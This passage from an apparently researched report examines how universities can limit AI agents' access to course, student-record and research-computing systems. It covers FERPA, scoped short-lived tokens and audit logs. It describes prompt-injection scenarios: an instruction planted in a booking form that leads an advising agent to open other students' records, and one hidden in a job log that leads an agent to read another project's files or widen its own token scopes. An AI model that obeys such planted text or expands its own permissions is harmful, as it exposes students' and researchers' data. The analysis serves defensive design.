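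Some universities delay some features for all users. CU Boulder has left connectors to a later phase of its ChatGPT Edu rollout and requires security, privacy and data-governance reviews for any integration with university data. California Community Colleges (2026) warns faculty and staff that IT may delay an AI tool to test it in isolation. These tests should include attempts at prompt injection, and they seem worth some delay.

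Other functions become unavailable, at least temporarily. Stanislaus State's *Use of ChatGPT* restricts custom GPTs from outside the university and directs users to rebuild them in the workspace, though it says the copies may lack some features. A lecturer who relies on an outside GPT therefore has to spend time replacing it.

For the TA's agent to use Canvas through Wharton's MCP interface, the university would also need a monitoring team that can read the logs of ChatGPT, the interface and Canvas, and can act on a problem within an agreed time. Wharton thinks its monitoring capacity may limit how many systems it can connect. It also wants training to cover approval fatigue.

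If approved tools are slow or limited, people may turn to their own accounts. Michigan State University allows staff to keep a personal ChatGPT account alongside the university's, but the personal account has none of the university's data protections or settings. An employee who gives up on a connector request could connect her personal account to the same files, if the file store allows it. The university would then have less control than if it had approved the request.

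Inside Higher Ed's *Data Shows AI “Disconnect” in Higher Ed Workforce* (2026) reports that 94% of higher education workers use AI tools, but only 54% know their institution's policies on them. Someone who doesn't know the policy may still be using an approved product, so the 40-point gap doesn't measure unapproved use. Campus Technology's *The Shadow AI Threat* (2025) cites a study by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, in which 77% of institutions had some AI strategy and 27% gave governance and compliance meaningful attention. None of these figures shows how many people turned to an unapproved tool because their university had refused something.

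Isaac Galvan, who directs EDUCAUSE's cybersecurity and privacy community, told EdTech Magazine that overly restrictive policies may cause resentment, hold back innovation or lead people to ignore them. Michigan State's blanket block on connectors could have these effects, especially if requests take weeks. San José State's limits seem less likely to drive people away, because most people can tolerate pressing "send" themselves.

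### Reviews timed to the semester

In the same article, Sandeep Kumbhat, a technology executive at Okta, proposed that universities review access when semesters and enrolments change instead of once a year. In each review, a manager or system owner confirms that each person or agent still needs their permissions. Okta sells software for such reviews, but the idea suits campuses because many jobs and courses there end on known dates.

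Suppose a university reviews access every June and the TA's appointment ends in December. If nobody removes her agent's connection to the course files, it could last another six months. Reviewing access at the end of every term would catch it within weeks, but a university with three terms would have to run three reviews a year instead of one.

For the TA, an expiry date would be even simpler. The university knows her appointment's end date when it hires her, so it could set her agent's access to end on that date without a review. Reviews make more sense for people whose dates change, such as a visiting scholar who stays an extra term. Neither method would work for a browser agent, which has no permission of its own to expire or be reviewed.

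## An advising agent and the law on student records

An academic adviser preparing to meet a student has to look up the student's grades, remaining degree requirements and current courses. An agent could do this for her and write a page of notes. In the United States, the main law governing the agent's access to these records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers every department of any university that receives money from a federal education program. FERPA limits who may see a student's record and for what reason, but it doesn't require access to end when the task ends.

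### Who may read a record without consent

The regulations on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page define an education record as anything directly related to a student that the university, or somebody acting for it, maintains. A university normally needs the student's signed and dated consent before it discloses identifiable information from such a record. Advising would be hard to run if every disclosure needed consent, so staff rely on an exception in section 99.31(a)(1), which lets a university show records to "school officials" without consent if it has determined that they have "legitimate educational interests" in the records.

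The university defines both terms itself and must publish its criteria in a yearly notice to students. For example, under *Access to Student Records* at PCOM, an osteopathic medical college in Philadelphia, an official has a legitimate interest if she needs the information for tasks listed in her job description or contract.

When the U.S. Department of Education amended the FERPA regulations, it explained in *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) that a university violates FERPA if it discloses a record to someone solely because that person is a school official. The official must also have a legitimate educational interest, which AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professor*, a column from the association of registrars and admissions officers, describes as applying to "a particular student or category of students". An adviser's assigned students seem to be such a category.

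The agent probably can't be a school official. The regulations define disclosure as giving a "party" access to information, and a party as an individual, agency, institution or organization. Software is none of these. The university therefore has to identify the people and companies that receive the information when the agent reads a record. They include the adviser and any outside company that runs the agent or its language model.

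### When an AI company counts as a school official

An outside company can qualify as a school official if it meets three conditions:

- It performs a service for which the university would otherwise use employees.
- The university has direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company follows FERPA's limits on use and redisclosure. It may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and may not pass them on without consent unless an exception applies.

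Preparing notes for advisers should meet the first condition easily. The second depends mostly on the contract. In 2008, one commenter asked how the rule applied to email services from companies such as Microsoft and Google. The U.S. Department of Education replied that the contract should bar the provider from using the records or letting anyone see them except as the university requires. It didn't matter where the company kept its servers. By the same reasoning, a contract for an advising agent should bar the company from training its other products on student records.

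An adviser's personal AI account has no such contract behind it, so the company that provides it probably wouldn't qualify.

### Technical limits and written policies

Section 99.31(a)(1)(ii) requires a university to use "reasonable methods" to ensure that officials can access only the records in which they have a legitimate interest. Those methods can be technical, such as a student information system (SIS) that shows an adviser only her own students' records. A university without physical or technical controls may rely on a written policy, but it must ensure that the policy is effective.

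In 2008, one commenter worried that small schools couldn't afford automated controls. The Department answered that the standard was flexible enough to suit different budgets, though it reserved the right to judge whether a school's methods worked. Another commenter, the parent of a child in special education, described software that let every school official in her district read the education plan of every special education student. The Department said her case illustrated the need for adequate controls.

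An agent whose service account can read the whole SIS looks a lot like that software, unless something else limits what each adviser can get from it. A written policy would be a weak limit, because an agent may fail to follow written instructions, as Replit's did. A university that relies on policy to restrain its staff would probably struggle to show that the same policy restrained an agent.

FERPA generally requires a university to record each disclosure of a student's information, including who received it and why, but exempts disclosures to school officials. In 2008, a commenter asked the Department of Education to require an audit trail covering outside companies. The Department refused, calling the requirement "overly burdensome and unworkable".

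### Financial data and the Safeguards Rule

Loan and financial aid data come under a second set of regulations, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule. The rule covers financial institutions, including universities, because they handle student lending and federal aid. *§ 314.4 Elements*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), comes closer to least privilege than FERPA does. It requires institutions to limit authorized users to the customer information they need "to perform their duties and functions", review those limits periodically, log what authorized users do, and watch for unauthorized access.

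Two other duties affect an agent. Anyone who uses a system must sign in with multi-factor authentication, unless the official in charge of security approves an equivalent in writing. An institution must choose service providers that can protect the data, bind them by contract and reassess them periodically.

The Safeguards Rule, also in the eCFR, lists an "agent" in its definition of an authorized user. The word almost certainly means a person or company acting for the institution, since the list ends with "or other person". A university can't assume that it gives software a right of access.

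The amount of data an agent can reach also affects whether the institution must report a breach. It must notify the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days of discovering a breach that involves at least 500 consumers. The theft of unencrypted aid data for one adviser's 300 students would fall below that threshold, but the theft of the same data for all 30,000 students at a large university would exceed it.

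### What the law leaves open

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. Under FERPA, access depends on whether the official has a legitimate interest in the record, but under the GDPR a university would also have to consider whether the adviser's notes need a student's date of birth or home address. The Safeguards Rule is narrower and requires institutions to review how long they keep data so that they don't hold it unnecessarily.

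| | What US law requires | What a task-scoped permission would add |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read the record | a school official with a legitimate interest | one agent, for one adviser |
| Which records | those the official has a legitimate interest in; for financial data, what her duties require | one student's, and only the parts the notes use |
| For how long | no fixed limit on an official's access | until the notes are ready |
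| How to enforce it | reasonable methods, which may include an effective policy | software refuses everything else |
| What to log | activity involving financial data; FERPA exempts school officials | every look-up, with its purpose |

The U.S. Department of Education doesn't seem to have issued guidance on agents that read student records, but its index, the *SPPO Guidance List* (2025), dates from June 2025 and wouldn't include anything issued later. In a January 2026 policy memo, *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, Langevine urged the Department to issue binding guidance that would limit how universities use student data for AI.

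After the Canvas break-in, Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026) told institutions to confirm that companies connected to their systems have "no unnecessary access to student data". The U.S. Department of Education (2026) wrote to Instructure on 12 May that FERPA violations had likely occurred. It asked for the company's access control policy, with "least privilege" in brackets, along with its reviews of user access and its policies on AI. This request suggests what an investigator would want to see, although it sets no standard for agents.

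Universities have filled part of the gap with their own instructions. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* tells staff not to connect AI tools to its systems without approval, to use least privilege, and to have a person review any action an AI tool suggests before it happens.

### Three ways to connect the agent

The numbers in this example design are invented. A university has 30,000 students and 100 advisers, each responsible for 300 students. On a typical day, 40 advisers use the agent, and each has 12 appointments. For each appointment, the agent makes four look-ups: the transcript, the remaining degree requirements, the current courses and the notes from earlier meetings. It can't change anything in the SIS.

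The university could run the agent under a service account that can read every record, or let it use the adviser's access to the records of her 300 students. It could also give the agent access to one student's record from half an hour before the appointment until the appointment starts. In that case, the scheduling system would confirm the appointment, and the identity service would use token exchange to issue a token naming the adviser, the agent and the student.

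The table compares the three in record-hours, where one record-hour means that the agent could read one student's record for one hour.

| The agent uses | Records within reach at one time | Record-hours per day, 40 advisers | Other students' records a planted instruction could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| a service account | 30,000 | 720,000 | 29,999 |
| the adviser's own access | 300 | 288,000 | 299 |
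| one record before each appointment | 1 | 240 | 0 |

The student could plant the instruction, for instance in the booking form's "reason for visit" box. The zero in the last row assumes that the agent restarts for each student with no memory of the previous one.

Giving the agent the adviser's own access probably satisfies FERPA, if the university has properly limited that access to her assigned students and has the right contract with the AI company. She has a legitimate interest in those records, and the agent reads them for her work. The law doesn't require the university to reduce the agent's access from 288,000 record-hours to 240. A service account that can read every student's records is harder to defend. The university might argue that its software shows each adviser only her own students, but it would then be relying on that software to restrict the agent.

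The third option depends on who can make an appointment. If the agent can write to the adviser's calendar, an instruction planted in a booking form could lead it to book a meeting with any student and so open that student's record. The scheduling system should therefore let only the student or the adviser make appointments, not the agent. Cancelling an appointment should also close the record early.

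When a student arrives without an appointment, the adviser can open the student's records herself, as she does now, or add an appointment on the spot and wait for the notes. As with the submissions gateway, the service that fetches the records still needs standing access to the SIS.

### The interruptions

The agent makes four look-ups for each of an adviser's 12 daily appointments, or 48 a day. Suppose one in five leads it to something its permission doesn't cover, so it has to ask for another permission. For example, a transcript may mention transfer credits that another office is still evaluating, or the list of current courses may show a block on registration because of an unpaid bill.

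Each adviser would therefore be interrupted by an average of 9.6 requests a day, or 384 across all 40 advisers. The one-in-five rate is an assumption, though Noyan's classifier withheld a needed permission in a similar share of its test tasks. If the requests were spread at random over the look-ups, about seven of an adviser's 12 daily appointments would include at least one.

The request may also arrive while the adviser is talking to another student, because the agent starts preparing for the 10:00 appointment at 9:30. She would then have to read the request during that conversation or start the 10:00 appointment with incomplete notes.

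The agent could instead prepare all 12 sets of notes at 8:00, opening one record at a time, so the adviser could answer the ten requests in one sitting. The records would be open for even less time. But the notes for a 4:00 appointment would be eight hours old, and a student who dropped a course at noon would get advice based on the old schedule. The adviser might also start approving requests without reading them, as people using coding agents do.

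She can approve a request only for information she may see herself. Requests for anything else, such as a disability file, would have to go to the data steward responsible for it. If one steward had to decide all 384 daily requests, at one minute each, the work would take 6.4 hours a day. The university would need either another employee or fewer requests.

### A standing rule for common cases

After a few weeks, the university might find from the log that three-quarters of the requests concern registration blocks and transfer credits. It could then add a standing rule that opens both automatically for any student with an appointment. Each adviser's interruptions would fall from 9.6 a day to 2.4, and the total from 384 to 96.

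In return, the agent would get some access it didn't need. Before the rule, it opened these two items 7.2 times a day for each adviser, and only after she had agreed. Under the rule, it could open both for all 12 students, or 24 items a day, so about 17 would be over-grants. This seems a good trade because the agent could still open each item only in the half hour before a real appointment.

The same rule could do much more harm if somebody attached it to the adviser's assigned students instead of her appointments. The agent could then read 600 items at any hour, and the university would have recreated a static grant for the data it had tried to protect. The number of prompts would stay the same, so nobody would notice the change from the prompts alone.

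The university can also make the rule safer by giving the agent less information. An adviser needs to know that a student can't register and which office can fix it, but she rarely needs to know how much the student owes. If the agent receives only "registration blocked, contact the bursar", it can't leak the balance. This would also fit the Safeguards Rule, which limits employees' access to the information their duties require.

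### What the log must record

Suppose a student learns in her last term that she lacks a required course, although her adviser's notes from October said she had met every requirement. She wants to know whether the SIS was wrong, the agent misread it, or the adviser ignored a warning. She may also want to know why the adviser could see an unpaid bill mentioned in the notes.

Under FERPA, she can inspect her education records, and the university must respond within 45 days. If she believes a record is inaccurate or violates her privacy, she can ask the university to change it and demand a hearing if it refuses. The decision must be based only on evidence presented at the hearing, so if a log is missing, neither side may be able to prove what the agent read.

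She can't sue the university under FERPA itself, but she can complain to the U.S. Department of Education. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that the law creates no private right to sue and that the Education Department's privacy office is mainly responsible for enforcement. Under the arrangement in the Education Department's *Student Privacy Protection Partnership*, the Justice Department reviews complaints and investigates, while the Education Department makes the final decision.

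FERPA doesn't require a log of the agent's look-ups if everyone involved is a school official, but the university would have trouble answering her without one. Each entry could look like this:

| The log records | Example | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| the time | 7 October 2026, 9:34 | whether the record changed afterwards |
| the adviser and the agent | adviser 17, notes agent, version 3 | who was responsible, and which version of the software ran |
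| the student and the purpose | student 20418, appointment 5521 at 10:00 | whether there was a legitimate interest |
| what the agent asked for | degree requirements, version of 6 October | whether the SIS or the agent was wrong |
| the permission and its source | granted by the appointment rule | whether a rule or a person allowed the access |
| the result | allowed | whether the agent tried to go further and failed |
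| where the information went | the university's AI workspace, note 8830 | which companies received it |
| what the adviser did | edited and saved the note at 9:52 | whether a person checked the text |

The log has to identify which version of a record the agent read, a detail that is easy to forget. If it shows only that the agent read the degree requirements, nobody can tell months later whether the requirements were wrong on 7 October or the agent misread them. The university also has to keep the agent's original draft with the adviser's edited note so that it can tell whether the agent or the adviser introduced a mistake.

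The system can copy the identities of the adviser, the agent and the student from the narrow token into each entry. With a service account, the university would have to work out the adviser and the appointment from other logs, which it could do only if the logs' clocks and numbering agreed.

The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log. For 40 advisers, the log would record 1,920 look-ups a day, which would take little storage. The entries should name the items the agent read but not copy their contents, because the copies would form a second, less protected collection of student records.

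Even without those contents, the log may count as an education record, because it is directly related to a student and the university maintains it. The agent's notes almost certainly count as one. FERPA excludes notes that a person keeps to herself as a memory aid, but notes that an AI company's system wrote and stored are hard to fit into that exclusion. The university should expect students to ask for both the log and the notes, and advisers should read the agent's drafts knowing that the student may read them too.

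## Short-lived tokens in university research computing

Physicists needed credentials for unattended programs long before universities considered letting AI agents read student records. Their computing jobs run for hours or days at other institutions, with nobody present to sign in. Since 2017, universities and laboratories have been replacing credentials that let a job act as the researcher with short-lived tokens that list what the job may read and write. AI agents now work on these systems too, but usually with the researcher's full access.

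Expiring credentials are even older on campus. *Kerberos*, by Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, describes the service that MIT's Project Athena built in the 1980s to verify users' identities across the campus network. A user typed her password once per session and got tickets that worked for a limited time, so a stolen ticket soon became useless. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Kohl and Neuman, 1993) lists Jerome Saltzer, who had helped set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, as one of the designers. But a Kerberos ticket only proves who the user is, so each service still has to decide what she may do.

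### What a job carries

Until recently, a job on a shared research network carried an X.509 proxy certificate, a temporary credential that let it act as the researcher. A storage server checked who she was and applied her permissions. Anyone who copied the proxy from a remote machine could do whatever she could until it expired. Proxies lasted a week at CMS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), according to *CMS Token Transition* (Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025).

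SciTokens, a system from several US universities, sends the job a list of permissions instead. Withers, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *SciTokens*, explain how it works with HTCondor, a program that schedules research jobs:

1. The researcher signs in and submits a job file that names the input data and the place for the results.
2. HTCondor asks a token server for access to those locations. The server checks her identity and her group memberships.
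3. If she has the right to use them, the server issues a refresh token. It stays on the machine where she submitted the job, usually at her own university.
4. When the job starts elsewhere, HTCondor exchanges the refresh token for a short-lived access token and sends only that.
5. The storage server checks that a token server it trusts issued the token, and that the token's scope includes the requested data.
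6. If the job is still running when the token is about to expire, HTCondor gets another and sends it on.

The scope is a line of text. One from the IceCube neutrino experiment reads:

```
storage.read:/data/exp/IceCube storage.write:/data/user/dschultz
```

A job with this token can read the experiment's data and write to one user's directory. It can't use the token to overwrite a colleague's results or submit more jobs.

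HTCondor can also give a job different tokens for fetching data, computing, and saving results. A job that computes for two days therefore needs write permission only when it saves its results at the end.

The Open Science Grid, which shares computing among US institutions, was an early adopter of SciTokens. In about a year, 13 users used the tokens to make almost two million uploads from 60 sites. The users saw no consent screen because an administrator had already set the permissions for each project.

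### The move away from certificates

The group that runs computing for the LHC began work on tokens in 2017 and published a common format in 2019. Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, was the first institution in its field to switch its working systems to tokens. *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the laboratory has used tokens for all its grid jobs since early 2023.

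Fermilab gives the strongest credential the best protection. A refresh token lasts four weeks and can be renewed indefinitely, so it stays on a secured server. The researcher's machine gets a seven-day token for requesting access tokens from that server. The researcher can replace this seven-day token through Kerberos without opening a browser. The job gets an access token that lasts three hours, because it is sent to many machines and is the easiest to steal. A 24-hour job needs at least eight access tokens.

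Fermilab needed a lot of new software to use short-lived tokens. It found no suitable program for getting tokens from the command line, so it wrote one. It also rewrote its job submission system and extended the database that records what members of about 30 experiments may do. Its storage software, dCache, needed only configuration and bug fixes, because dCache's developers had helped define the token format.

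Automated jobs need a further service because no one is there to sign in for them. *A Managed Tokens Service for Securely Keeping and Distributing Grid Tokens* (2025) describes how Fermilab supplies tokens to the machines that submit such jobs, so that each experiment doesn't have to build its own system. The service still has to hold long-lived credentials, but it keeps them in one place.

IceCube, which keeps its data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had more difficulty. *IceCube Takes Flight with Pelican* (Schultz and Mansfield-Parisi, 2026) reports that the team began looking for a replacement in 2019, but the pandemic interrupted the work and there was no firm deadline. In May 2025, the service that issued the team's certificates stopped doing so, and the team found out only when it could no longer renew them.

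The team first tried to issue tokens with Keycloak, the sign-in software they already ran, but a bug limited each user to one custom scope at a time. If a physicist started a second job that needed different data, Keycloak replaced the first job's scope, and the first job's next token had the wrong permission. The team wrote its own token server instead, which checks each request against the existing file permissions. If a user requests a folder she can't access, her job fails at submission, before it uses any computing time.

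Other problems appeared once the system was running. One version of the file transfer program reported success when a transfer had failed. Transfers also depend on an outside server, which the old system didn't need, and that server has had frequent outages. Error messages can run to tens of lines without making clear what the user should do, so the team now publishes examples to help people distinguish a permission error from a temporary fault. Schultz and Mansfield-Parisi still consider the new system better than the old one.

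CMS is further behind. In early 2025, faults in two programs were delaying its move to tokens, one for submitting jobs to some sites and one for storage at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC. CMS expected to run jobs with tokens alone in 2026 and to stop depending on personal certificates well before 2030.

### How narrow and how short

CMS also worked out how many tokens it would need. It moved an average of 900,000 files a day in 2024, and its software uses seven tokens for each transfer. Separate tokens for every file would therefore mean more than six million a day, or about 70 a second. If the files in a dataset share their tokens, the number falls sharply:

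| Tokens cover | Lifetime | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| one file | not specified | over 6 million |
| one dataset | one hour | 50,000 |
| one dataset | one week | 40,000 |

Cutting the token lifetime from a week to an hour increases the load by only a quarter, while narrowing the scope from a dataset to a file multiplies it by about 120.

Tokens with shorter lifetimes require a more reliable token server. Bockelman and colleagues estimate that with one-hour tokens, the server must be available 99.7% of the time, which allows about 26 hours of downtime a year. With one-week tokens, it could be down for a few days. Fermilab chose a three-hour lifetime partly to give its staff time to repair a broken service. IceCube could use much shorter lifetimes, but found ten minutes more practical than the default minimum of five, because HTCondor needs time to send new tokens to running jobs and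 recover from errors.

These tokens expire quickly, but many still grant everything a user's role allows, even though the format supports narrower scopes. CMS tokens typically cover the top level of a storage area, and the experiment plans to narrow them to single datasets over several years. At Fermilab, a job starts with the default scopes for the researcher's role, and she can ask for a weaker token. Doing so requires typing many options, so experts on each experiment usually write scripts for their colleagues.

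### Agents with the researcher's account

Agents can access research systems through Globus, a set of cloud services for moving data and running computations. Researchers can sign in with their campus accounts. Each service defines its own scopes, and *Serverless Supercomputing* (2019) gives the example of "execute_function", which covers running code on a connected computer. *Linking Scientific Instruments and HPC* (2022) describes the delegation tokens that Globus issues to let a service act for the user.

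For an agent, "execute_function" is a very broad permission. The agent can write the function itself, so it can probably do anything the user's account can do on that computer.

In *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025), Pan, Chard and colleagues describe building MCP servers for Globus and trying them with Claude in four projects. In one, the agent downloaded protein sequences to a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, aligned them, copied the data to a second supercomputer in California, and compared three methods of reconstructing the proteins' evolution. The agent worked with the user's credentials, and the servers acquired extra scopes as needed. Pan and colleagues ran the servers on the user's own computer because managing sign-ins and token renewal on a shared server was too complicated.

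The agent sometimes gave the wrong path for a file transfer, then read the error message and corrected itself. It also repeated mistakes and didn't always finish the task. The demonstrations showed what agents could do but included no planted attacks, so they don't show whether the permissions were safe.

*PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers at four US universities that is closer to something a campus could offer. A scientist signs in with her university account and uses an agent to write and run scientific workflows. Each session gets a new token for the job scheduler, which she and the agent share. The agent can edit files in her project without asking, but by default she has to approve every workflow it submits.

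In one project, the agent was reconstructing images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. After two failed runs, it found that three of the four software packages the job needed had not been built properly. It rebuilt them with the user's approval and submitted the workflow again. All 55 jobs succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed only two prompts.

Studio has no shared service account, so the scheduler can trace every job to a person. However, the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's own, so its log can't show whether the user or the agent submitted a job. The University of Missouri System found the same weakness in Canvas tokens. Studio keeps separate records of the agent's activity, but it saves the commands the agent ran only if the user has agreed.

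Agents are also used in production at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, where visiting scientists study materials with X-rays. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a shared MCP hub that connects agents to instruments and, through Globus and other services, to supercomputers. Each system would keep enforcing its own permissions, and a person would approve anything irreversible. The agent would also get one tool for taking an image instead of separate control over motors, shutters and detectors. According to *ASCEND* (2026), the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering offers its researchers a chat service with scheduler tools and policy controls.

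The remaining danger is that an account often covers more than one project. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes an agent investigating why a job in project A failed. The job's log contains a planted instruction to read files from project B. Because the user belongs to both projects, the system doesn't flag the access. Li reports no attack rates, and his benchmark for such cases is still in development. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that derives limits from an agent's task and can stop its job if it exceeds them.

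Narrow job tokens don't solve this problem, because the agent acts before HTCondor issues them. At IceCube, the job file lists the scopes the job needs. If an agent wrote that file, it would be choosing its own permissions, and the token server would check only whether the user was allowed to have them. An instruction hidden in a log could lead the agent to add another folder to the list. Studio's approval step would be a good place to catch this, provided the user could see the scopes and read them.

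### What student systems could borrow

The physicists' approach carries over best to tasks that somebody can describe in advance. The TA's feedback agent has such a task. In IceCube's notation, its scope might be:

```
storage.read:/hist-210/submissions storage.write:/hist-210/drafts
```

The university could fill in this line from its list of courses, so neither the TA nor the agent would have to write it.

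The university could even issue a separate token for each essay, which would suit an agent that restarts between essays. If 2,000 courses each had 60 essays a week, the university would issue 120,000 tokens a week, or about 17,000 a day. That is roughly a third of the number CMS calculated for its transfers with one-hour tokens.

The advising agent is a harder case. Its four regular look-ups are predictable, but a transcript may lead it to a record that nobody listed. When a research job lacks a permission, it fails, and the researcher can correct the job file and submit it again. An adviser with a student in her office doesn't have time for that. Researchers haven't solved this problem either. Li lists how to define the scope of an exploratory task as an open question.

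*Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of the GlueX physics experiment at Jefferson Lab, suggests giving agents broad read-only access for finding data but letting them start only registered workflows. Each workflow would have an owner and fixed limits on its inputs. Broad read access is reasonable for data that a collaboration already shares but not for student records, so a university should borrow only the registered workflows. The registrar could approve a look-up called "remaining requirements" that returns only one student's missing courses. The agent could choose among approved look-ups as it worked, without permission to search the whole database.

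Universities also have much less control over their software than the physicists do. Fermilab and IceCube could write the parts they lacked, and the developers of their storage software cooperated. A university can't rewrite Canvas, so it would need a gateway or help from its developer, Instructure. IceCube controlled its own storage and had experienced programmers, but it still took six years from its first inquiries to the switch, although the project stalled for part of that time.

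A campus could switch gradually, as Fermilab did. For about two years, Fermilab sent certificates along with tokens so that jobs could still reach services that didn't accept tokens. During that time, a thief could have stolen the certificate instead of the token. A university that kept the TA's full Canvas token as a backup for a narrower one would have the same problem, so it should set an end date for the backup and announce it in advance, which nobody did for IceCube.
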